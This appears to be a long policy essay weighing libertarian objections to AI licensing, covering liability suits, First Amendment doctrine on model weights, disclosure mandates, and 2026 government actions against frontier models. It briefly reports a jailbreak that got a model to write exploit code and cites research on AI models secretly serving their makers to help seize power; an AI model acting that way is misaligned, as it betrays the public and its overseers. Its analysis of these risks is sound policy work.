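Critics accuse the AI industry of telling legislators that existing law is enough and then telling judges that it doesn't apply. A lawsuit against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, comes close to proving them right. Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million investment in the company in 2023. A Florida mother sued it in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In January 2025, the same month Perault wrote that existing laws already covered most harmful conduct, Character.AI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the Constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech. The defendants also disputed that the service was a "product" under liability law. The judge let most of the case go ahead in May, and the parties later agreed to settle.

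If those arguments had succeeded, the mother would have had much less existing law to rely on. The contradiction is only partial, because an investor doesn't write the legal briefs of every company it backs, and defense lawyers usually raise any argument that might work. But legislators should not accept "existing law is enough" from people who would benefit if courts decided otherwise without knowing which laws those people think apply, and to whom.

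OpenAI's public answers about Hugging Face don't fit the charge as well. It called LASST's suit "completely without merit" and complained that California had singled it out, but neither amounts to saying that the law doesn't cover AI. A company that argues it took reasonable care accepts that it had a duty to do so. Anthropic has been more open about the uncertainty, warning in September that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. If a leading developer doesn't know whether existing law covers its agents, Perault can't assume that it does.

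Congress could settle part of the question. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. In October Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Opponents of new regulation can reasonably resist the power to block models, or a bill that holds developers liable for crimes they could not have prevented. They have less reason to resist a law that only confirms what they say is already true, such as California's rule that a company can't escape responsibility by blaming its AI.

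## Free speech and prior restraint

Character.AI's argument that a chatbot's words are protected speech can also be used against licensing. Opponents reason that a language model produces expression, or is at least a tool for producing it, so requiring a license to release one amounts to requiring permission to speak. American courts call that kind of requirement a prior restraint and presume that it violates the First Amendment. Castro considers AI models closer to publishing than to drugs. He points out that American law normally punishes defamation or fraud after publication rather than requiring official approval beforehand.

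If the free-speech argument against licensing succeeds, a court could strike down a licensing law no matter how many lives the law saved. Whether the argument succeeds depends on what counts as speech and on why the government refuses a license.

### Inserra's case

David Inserra of the Cato Institute makes a broader libertarian case in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* (Inserra, 2024). He argues that AI helps people say what they want to say, for example by translating it, and that government regulation is the greatest threat to this. He also dislikes some of AI companies' own restrictions, such as Google's Gemini refusing to draw white people when users asked for them. But a dissatisfied user can switch to another chatbot in minutes, without losing an audience as they would by leaving a social network.

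Inserra thinks regulation would leave users with fewer alternatives because it would keep new companies out of the market and because officials would press developers to suppress what those officials consider misinformation or hate speech. The first reason is the regulatory capture argument again. The second is about censorship, but Inserra says only that explicit rules on viewpoints "could raise constitutional issues".

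He also accepts that companies should stop their models from producing malware or instructions for bioweapons. A licensing test limited to those dangers would therefore target material he agrees developers should block. His remaining objection would be that officials shouldn't decide what to block, or that they would extend the test to other material.

### The encryption precedent

The main precedent comes from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. Source code is the version of a program that programmers read and write. US export rules covered encryption software, so he needed a license to post the code online, where foreigners could read it. He sued, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 in his favor.

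In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), Judge Betty Fletcher held that the encryption export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. She found that they required a license before scientific publication, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. One problem, according to Internet Library, was that the government had no firm deadline for deciding applications and appeals.

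The encryption rules closely resemble AI licensing, since officials feared that software would help America's enemies and wanted to approve it before release. But Fletcher's opinion is not binding. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999, when it ordered a rehearing before a larger group of judges in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (Hug, 1999). The government relaxed the rules a few months later, and the court never ruled on the question again.

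### Whether weights are speech

People can read the source code of the encryption program Snuffle, but they can't read a model's weights. An article on the legal site Lawfare denied that there was a general right to distribute weights. The software engineer Alec Muffett, in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, called the claim "poppycock" and predicted that people would print weights on T-shirts. Campaigners had done that with encryption code in the 1990s. But at 500 numbers a page, the weights of a 100-billion-parameter model would fill 200 million pages, and a reader would learn almost nothing from them.

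In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis of AI licensing, Alex Mark and Aaron Scher compare model weights to object code, the form of a program that machines run, and read the *Bernstein* opinion as denying protection to object code. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but probably not weights. Both work for organizations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI and call licensing sound policy, so their view of weights suits their cause. They also reach a conclusion that does not suit it, that courts would probably protect much of what people write with a model.

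In February 2026 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, made it harder to prove that code is speech. Defense Distributed, which publishes files for 3D-printing guns, had challenged a New Jersey law that made it a crime to distribute such code to anyone who isn't a licensed gun manufacturer (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). The court accepted that the First Amendment can cover code but upheld the dismissal of the case because the company had not pleaded the necessary "indicia of expressiveness" (quoted by the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, 2026). Under this test, Larkfield would have to explain what it was communicating by publishing its weights.

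In April the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case, leaving in place its ruling upholding New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files (Knapp, 2026). In August Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code needs any further sign of expressiveness to be protected.

The doctrine against prior restraint grew out of England's licensing of the printing press, which ended in 1695, so a machine can matter to free speech even if it carries no message itself. A language model resembles a press because people use it largely to produce words. Courts haven't settled whether those words are speech when a model generates them. Lyons (2026) notes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the judge in the Character.AI case said in 2025 that she was "not prepared" to decide this at an early stage.

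Lyons argues that the First Amendment protects many AI outputs. Mark and Scher reach a similar conclusion about text that a person creates with a model, partly because the amendment protects readers as well as speakers. The Supreme Court has, for example, upheld Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda. But the political right is divided, and the America First Policy Institute questions whether chatbot conversations deserve any protection.

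### When a license is constitutional

Even if releasing a model is speech, some licensing laws could be constitutional. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films but explained what an acceptable one would need. Drawing on that case and others, Mark and Scher list four safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

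An "FDA for AI" would conflict with the last of these requirements, because Larkfield would have to prove that its model was safe enough. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come closer to meeting the requirements, because the Secretary must justify them and the developer can challenge them in court. Writing clear standards for either system would be harder while experts disagree about which abilities are dangerous.

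The standard of review depends on whether a rule is content-based, meaning that it applies because of what someone says. Courts apply strict scrutiny to content-based rules, so the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive strict scrutiny. Content-neutral rules face intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonably close fit between the rule and that interest. Content-neutral rules also don't need all four safeguards, but they must still include standards that limit officials' discretion.

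A cybersecurity test looks content-neutral because the tester records whether the model broke into a practice network. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly expressive but upheld a ban on posting it, because the ban targeted what the code did. A biology test is harder to classify because the grader has to read the model's answers and judge the information in them. Mark and Scher think courts may treat such a test as content-based, and they advise legislators to prepare for strict scrutiny.

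### Two reasons for refusing a license

If an agency asked Larkfield's model about immigration and gun control and refused a license because it disliked the answers, that would be viewpoint discrimination. A court would almost certainly strike down the refusal, even if the procedure was prompt and orderly.

A discussion draft by Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn would require outside audits, though not a license, to prevent AI systems from discriminating by political affiliation. The Cato Institute objects that this could force a model built for Jewish users to produce antisemitic content. Cato would rather let customers choose among models with different views.

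Suppose the agency refuses Larkfield a license because its model guided amateurs through the difficult steps of making a pathogen. The government clearly has a compelling interest in preventing that. Mark and Scher cite a 2010 Supreme Court decision that upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution. The government didn't have to prove that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. But that ban concerned help to known terrorist groups, whereas Larkfield would sell its model to the public.

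In a 1979 case closer in subject, a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right. The government had direct evidence of what a hydrogen bomb could do. A court might want comparably strong evidence that Larkfield's model could help an amateur cause an epidemic, and a licensing agency may not have it.

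The refusal could also fail because it is too broad. If one answer in a million is dangerous, refusing to license the model suppresses the other 999,999. If Larkfield proposed to sell access with a filter that worked at blocking the dangerous answers, a court might consider that the narrower solution. But if Larkfield wanted to publish the weights, users could remove the filter, and refusal might be the only effective rule. The free-speech argument could therefore protect a closed model better than an open one.

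An official who dislikes a model's politics might refuse to license it and cite its biology test result as the reason. Publishing a numerical standard before the test would make this pretext easier to detect.

Two rulings from September 2026 involve a similar contrast between political expression and harm to individuals. A federal judge held that Montana could not enforce its law on AI-generated election images against a former legislator and his political action committee. The ruling protected only the plaintiffs, according to *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (O'Neil, 2026). In Minnesota, another judge refused to block a ban on "nudification" technology, which creates fake nude images of people. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge found the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state".

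Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticized the Minnesota judge for also holding it against xAI that the company waited almost three months to sue. Neither case involved a license to release a model.

### Compelled disclosure

A transparency mandate raises a different problem, because it makes a company speak. a16z argues that such a mandate may be unconstitutional if the required information is controversial, not factual or too burdensome to provide. It would accept a short list of "AI model facts", including a model's builder, release date, intended uses, supported languages and license terms, but the public could not learn from these how dangerous the model is.

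The firm's conditions follow the most lenient of three legal tests. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain how they differ:

- **Zauderer review** applies to factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service. The requirement must reasonably relate to a substantial government interest and not be unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive.
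- **Central Hudson review** applies to other commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary. The outcome is harder to predict.
- **Strict scrutiny** applies when a required statement isn't commercial speech. The government usually loses.

Courts have been narrowing the government's power to require disclosure of uncontroversial facts since 2018, when the Supreme Court blocked a California law that made crisis pregnancy centers post certain notices. It held that abortion was not an uncontroversial topic. The Ninth Circuit later blocked another California law because it made online companies "opine on" risks to children. A law requiring Larkfield to assess its own model's catastrophic risk could face the same objection. A rule requiring it to report a break-in or state how much compute it used would be easier to defend, because it would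 require only facts.

The first major test for AI is California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He found that it probably regulated commercial speech, applied the Central Hudson test, and warned that xAI might still win later. Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the company asked the Ninth Circuit on November 18 to reverse him, and that the court had not published a decision by November 28.

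A broad victory for the company could also endanger California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich of LASST, which supports California in the case, expects the state to win. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization, also supports the state, arguing that accurate information about products helps people make decisions.

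Andreessen Horowitz is right that there are limits on what legislators can make companies say. But opponents who propose transparency instead of licensing undermine their own proposal if they also argue that companies can't be required to discuss danger. The public would then learn about a model's risks mainly from what its developer chose to publish.

### If model weights are not speech

If courts held that model weights are not speech, opponents could no longer claim that every license to release a model is a prior restraint, but other parts of their argument would still stand.

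| Rule | If releasing weights is speech | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal over political answers | Almost certainly invalid | Still very likely invalid |
| Refusal over a cyberattack test | Could survive with safeguards | Probably valid |
| Refusal over help with a pathogen | Uncertain; may face strict scrutiny | Probably valid, unless the court focuses on users' speech |
| Required facts about a model | Often valid | No change |
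| Required opinions about its dangers | Doubtful | No change |

The rule about political answers would still fail because its purpose is to control what people read. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, even though paper and ink aren't speech. The arguments about disclosure would stay the same because a company's reports are its own words.

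Research papers would also keep their protection. Mark and Scher think a law that classified AI research as secret would be harder to defend than a license for models. To stop publication, the government would have to meet the standard from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case by showing that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

State "right to compute" laws could protect developers even without a ruling that model weights are speech. Montana enacted the first in 2025. It allows state and local governments to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only when demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This test resembles strict scrutiny, but it applies whether or not the computing is expressive. If a Montana agency tried to require a license for training a model, a developer could challenge the rule without explaining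 what its weights communicate.

The protection in Montana's statute has limits. A license aimed only at models that help make pathogens might pass the test. The legislature could also override the statute with a later licensing law, which it couldn't do if the right were in the state constitution. And a state law can't stop Congress from creating a federal licensing agency.

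## Government control of AI as the greater danger

The First Amendment could stop an agency from refusing a license over the political slant of a model's answers, but it does little about threats that officials make in private. Many opponents regard such threats as the worst danger of licensing. They argue that licensing would concentrate the power it was meant to limit, because anyone who can refuse a release can also extract concessions from AI companies, punish critics and keep the best models for the government.

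### The value of a threat

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that if officials vet models before release, companies will need the government's approval to earn revenue from them, so an administration can ask for something in return. The institute grants that the first requests may serve the public, but fears that later ones could restrict speech. It points to China, where the government decides which AI products people may use and what content those products may produce.

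Suppose an AI company expects to earn $100 million a month from a new model, and an official can delay its license for three months before a court steps in. The delay would cost the company $300 million. If the official hints that dropping a $50 million lawsuit against the government would speed up approval, the company has good reason to drop it, even if it is sure to win both that lawsuit and the license case. The official never has to refuse the license, so a judge or journalist has no refusal to examine.

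Cato made this argument in May 2026, when the White House was considering pre-approval of AI. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *AI Pre-Approval Proposal Could Hand Washington a Kill Switch Over Speech* (2026), Cato warned that an "FDA for AI" could become a "kill switch" over speech and innovation. Cato expected regulatory capture and censorship, and feared that officials would use approval as a weapon.

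In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attack a more drastic bill, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September. It would pause AI development indefinitely and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Sanders has also proposed that the government take a 50 percent stake in frontier AI companies. Thierer and Thielman think the two proposals contradict each other, because a ban would shrink the profits the public is supposed to share, and they suspect that the real purpose is control.

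The contradiction doesn't prove that, because someone might want AI to develop slowly and also want the public to own half of the result. The two proposals would be more worrying if Congress passed both, because a government that owned half of Larkfield could profit by restricting Larkfield's competitors. But a flat ban gives officials fewer chances to favor particular companies than a license does, because it applies to every company. In the Sanders–Casar bill, the danger of favoritism comes mainly from the new department and from whoever decides when the pause ends.

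All these warnings assume that officials would misuse the power. People who already distrust the state need little persuading of this, and the events of 2026 give others some evidence for it.

### The Pentagon dispute and Executive Order 14409

The administration's quarrel with Anthropic began over a contract, when the company refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department moved to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day later. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the action against Anthropic, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. Anthropic was still fighting in court in June.

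Any customer may refuse to buy a product whose terms it dislikes. The designation went further because it could also discourage military contractors from dealing with Anthropic. The government was thus able to pressure an AI company without any power to license models.

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He told officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and told the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models were "covered frontier models". He also ordered a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. The public might therefore wait longer than 30 days for the model.

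Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials may do under that section, and another clause preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws, so it is weaker than a promise never to restrict a release. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so a company could not sue the government for breaking the disclaimer.

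The newsletter writer hightechir, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, argued that the framework would not stay voluntary. The test for which models are covered is classified, so a developer must approach the government to learn whether its model is one of them. Officials also help choose who gets early access, so taking part becomes a commercial advantage. Just Security was more confident that the law would restrain officials, and predicted that courts would immediately block a permit system with no plausible basis in statute.

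### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few partners working on cyber defense. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

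The order took effect at once and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

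David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, defended the order, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon. He also said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

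Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave the company's own account. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including a small Anthropic model and a Chinese one, and all eight could do it. If that is right, withdrawing Fable did almost nothing to stop an attacker from repeating what Amazon had done. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and its tests don't show what a better jailbreak might have revealed.

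The legal basis was also disputed. Export controls restrict what Americans send abroad and what technology they share with foreigners inside the country, which is called a "deemed export". Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the government's theory at least plausible on its face, though no administration had used export controls this way before. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. A customer who sends Fable a question gets an answer but not the model itself, and the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, to restrict access for foreigners from every country.

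Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, and who could decide to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). One of the Republicans, Jay Obernolte, was then working on his own AI bill. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law required no such review (S&P Global, 2026).

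The government had already begun to ease its controls on June 26, when it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter in which Lutnick noted, without giving details, that Anthropic had promised to cooperate with officials on "protocols and standards and releases". The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests.

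The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The company promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and significant computing power for testing and research. Some of these commitments continued almost two years of cooperation.

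The outcome supports the claim that officials can extract concessions by withholding permission, but not the claim about censorship. The published commitments all concern security, and a conscientious safety agency would want roughly the same ones. But nobody outside the talks can tell whether Anthropic promised anything else.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26. At the government's request, it instead released the model first to a small group of partners and gave the government their names. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't want this sort of review to become "the long-term default". Axios reported that the administration approved a broad release on July 8.

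This delay is better evidence of de facto licensing than the suspension of Fable. Lutnick had to invoke a law against Anthropic, which other companies could at least read and argue about, while officials only had to ask OpenAI. OpenAI may have agreed partly because it shared their concerns or wanted to protect its government business, but it had also just watched a competitor lose its best product overnight.

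Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework expressly doesn't restrict open models after release. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and who was allowed to see it.

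On September 29 Trump and six companies announced another agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Duball's report for a privacy association's news service was headlined *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

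In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Cato's Juan Londoño called the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, though it left other questions unanswered. This is hard to reconcile with his view of the testing framework. If a company can't safely refuse a voluntary test because officials might retaliate, it can't safely refuse to sign a voluntary accord with the same officials either. The accord is easier to defend than the framework, though, because its terms are public and no model release depends on them.

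### Whether this was licensing

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) argued in July that the administration had created "a licensing system in disguise", and that it might be worse than an FDA for AI. He thinks the FDA's methods would suit AI badly. But the FDA has to decide on technical grounds and give public reasons, companies can appeal its decisions, and Congress has defined its powers. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate privately over evidence that the public learned about from the press.

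He also concluded that companies that don't submit to the tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case doesn't show this, because Anthropic did submit, working with the government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards. If Sacks is right, Anthropic's offense was refusing a later request to withdraw the model. The case suggests that going through a voluntary review gives developers no protection afterwards, which is more troubling for them. With a formal license, Larkfield would at least normally know that it could sell its model until the agency gave a reason to revoke the license.

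Whether the informal system is worse overall than an approval agency depends on whether one cares more about lost innovation or arbitrary power. The informal system held back Fable for 18 days and GPT-5.6 for about 12, and it did not hold back most models at all. An approval agency would delay every frontier model by default, perhaps for months. A critic who cares mainly about lost innovation could reasonably prefer the events of June to an FDA for AI. Londoño's comparison is stronger for someone who cares about arbitrary power, because a slow agency that treats everyone alike is harder to use to reward friends and punish enemies.

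The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that supports stronger AI regulation than Cato does, reached a similar conclusion. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), written for the center by Adam Conner, argues that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single step did. Conner imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats, though nothing like this is known to have happened. He grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. His distrust comes largely from Trump's record of retaliation, while Cato would object to giving any president such power.

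The evidence on motive is mixed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order against Anthropic as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But the warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and two weeks later the administration held back a model from OpenAI, even though it was on much better terms with that company. The officials may have been frightened and in a hurry. Whatever the motive, libertarians can object that nobody outside the government was able to find out what it was.

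### Abuse without a licensing statute

The events are also awkward for opponents of licensing. They had warned for three years that a licensing law would let officials switch off AI models, and in June officials did so without one. Defeating every licensing bill would not have protected Fable. Lutnick used a 2018 law written mainly for other purposes, and the Pentagon used its rules on suppliers. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government resorts to such blunt tools because it has no trusted standard process for judging a model's risks and no proportionate remedies.

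Londoño drew a similar conclusion in July, asking Congress for a "statutorily bound regime" that would apply only to significant risks and subject regulators to constitutional checks. The Cato Institute also partly welcomed the June draft of the Great American AI Act, saying it balanced safety concerns with freedom from "overly prescriptive pre-release vetting". Cato added that light regulation can encourage innovation when it replaces unpredictable decisions by officials. It supported more money and staff for CAISI, and its greatest worry was that most of the new system would expire after three years.

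This is a change of emphasis for an institute that usually asks Congress to leave technology alone, but the institute still doesn't support licensing. Libertarians have long distinguished between general rules, which people can know in advance and plan around, and commands that an official issues case by case. Hayek regarded that distinction as the core of the rule of law. A libertarian who accepts it can oppose a new agency while officials have little power over AI, then support a statute once officials have found a great deal of power elsewhere.

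Others in the movement draw the opposite lesson. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump’s AI plan clears the field — then occupies it* argues that the real AI problem is government, rather than corporate misbehavior or a lack of oversight. On that view, a new statute would add to the powers officials already misuse. The objection is serious because an AI law doesn't cancel export controls unless Congress says so. Conner wants disclosure and court review for any restriction on a model, whatever law officials use. The FRONTIER Act would also bar other federal officials from restricting frontier models on the same grounds. Without such a provision, a statute could leave Larkfield facing a new regulator in addition to the old threats.

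### Power inside companies

Supporters of regulation object more broadly that an unregulated company may itself gather dangerous power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought argued in 2025 that advanced AI could let a small group seize control of a country, and they worried about heads of AI companies as well as heads of state. Leaders who attempt a coup today need the help of soldiers and officials, who may refuse, but leaders with enough capable AI systems might not need that help. The danger grows if one group has abilities that nobody else has, or if a model secretly serves its makers.

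Companies already make some of the choices that libertarians don't want governments to make. When Anthropic kept its first Mythos model from the public in April, it decided which companies could use the world's best hacking tool to fix their software. It may have chosen well, but nobody had elected it, and a hospital it left out could not appeal the decision. A developer can also use its best models internally for months before outsiders know what those models can do.

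A libertarian would reply that Larkfield can't jail anyone or collect taxes, that customers can leave it, and that the government can prosecute it if it attacks somebody. These differences are large, because rivals and the government can usually check a bad company, while only courts, elections and public resistance can check a bad government. The reply is weaker if Larkfield gets so far ahead that customers have no equivalent product, or if prosecutors don't know what its internal models are doing. It also assumes that the government can investigate Larkfield, which is part of what critics of light regulation want.

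Private concentration makes government control easier, too. In September Trump needed agreements with only six companies to cover most American frontier models. If a hundred companies could build such models, it would be much harder for an official to pressure them all quietly. Libertarians therefore have their own reason to worry about a concentrated industry. This supports their case against licensing to the extent that licensing keeps competitors out, but it also supports rules that force leading companies to disclose what they have built.

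Those rules need not require companies to get permission. Requiring Larkfield to tell outside auditors about its internal models would make it harder for the company to hide a dangerous advantage, without giving officials a veto over its products. The voluntary framework instead lets the government and the developer share a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. That may help to defend military networks, but during that time the most powerful company and the most powerful government have a tool that everyone else lacks.

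### Courts, criteria, appeals and auditors

Conner, Londoño and Anthropic all assume that legal safeguards could make government power over AI tolerable. On the day it lost Fable, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Events in June give some idea of how well each safeguard would work.

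The courts were too slow to affect the order. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged it on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The 2018 export law also exempts decisions under it from the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a plaintiff has to rely on narrower arguments. Even with a better law, Larkfield may not want to sue officials who will soon review its next model. Congress could reduce that problem by making the government go to a judge first, as Anthropic's October draft would, so that the company doesn't have to sue.

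Published criteria would have helped more, because the two sides disagreed about whether Amazon's finding was serious and had no agreed way to measure it. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, because other public models could do the same things. A government using that standard would have had to explain why it acted despite that low score.

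The usual argument for secrecy is that publishing a test would help developers or enemies prepare for it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether officials will review their model. An official could still misreport the result of a classified test, so someone independent with a security clearance would have to check it.

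Appeals weaken an official's threat of delay by shortening the wait. In the earlier example, Larkfield loses $100 million each month officials hold its model, and an official wants a concession that would cost the company $50 million.

| Time before the model is free | Cost of waiting | Does it pay to give in? |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | $300 million | Yes |
| 45 days, as under a provisional FRONTIER Act order | $150 million | Yes |
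| 18 days, as with Fable | $60 million | Barely |
| 10 days, with a very fast appeal | $33 million | No |

A fast appeal limits what officials can demand, but it doesn't remove the temptation to make demands, since an official could ask for a $30 million concession instead. It also gives the judge only a few days to understand a technical dispute. A rule that the model stays on the market until the government proves its case would limit officials much further, but a dangerous model would also stay on the market until then.

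Cato thinks licensed private auditors could expose a government that "might cry wolf" about the safety of a disfavored company's model, although it also worries that licensing them would lead to regulatory capture. An auditor with full access to Fable could have judged Amazon's report without working for either side. But the draft Great American AI Act called for audits only twice a year, and Lutnick acted three days after the release. The auditors would also have sent their reports to CAISI, which could revoke their licenses, so an official who couldn't threaten Larkfield might threaten its auditor instead. Auditors would protect Larkfield better if they could examine an emergency order within days and publish their conclusions, and if a court had to approve any license revocation.

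Together these safeguards would make abuse slower, more visible and less rewarding. They should satisfy a critic who mainly fears arbitrary decisions, but not one who expects officials to capture the auditors, rewrite the criteria and use another old statute when the new one restricts them. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) argued in October that limits on the government's power to punish AI companies were as urgent as limits on the companies.

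Getting those limits enacted will be difficult. After the midterm elections, Londoño (2026) predicted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members who want heavy regulation would have to compromise because the president could veto their bills. He saw this as an opening for a light federal law. But the president could also veto a bill to take away the informal powers that the administration used in June, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

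## Distrust of the state, arguments about AI, and commercial interest

Someone who expects officials to evade every safeguard will oppose licensing no matter what anyone learns about AI. Few of the opponents' published arguments rest on that expectation alone. The table separates the premises that would apply to any industry from those that depend on facts about AI.

| Argument | Premises that apply to any industry | Premises that need facts about AI |
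|---|---|---|
| Innovators deserve the benefit of the doubt | Free experiment brings large gains | People can correct a model's harms after release |
| Delay costs lives | Useful products do more good if they arrive sooner | Models will greatly speed up medicine, and testing them prevents few deaths |
| Licensing protects established companies | Companies influence their regulators, and waiting hurts poor companies most | Startups could otherwise reach the frontier |
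| Regulators can't know enough | Officials know less than the companies they oversee | Tests miss most dangers, or developers find them anyway |
| Rules should wait for proof of marginal risk | Rules should respond to added harm | Models add little to what people can already do |
| Compute is a bad trigger | Fixed numbers in laws go out of date | Training compute predicts danger poorly |
| The law should cover use | People should answer for the harm they do | Developers can't foresee or prevent most misuse |
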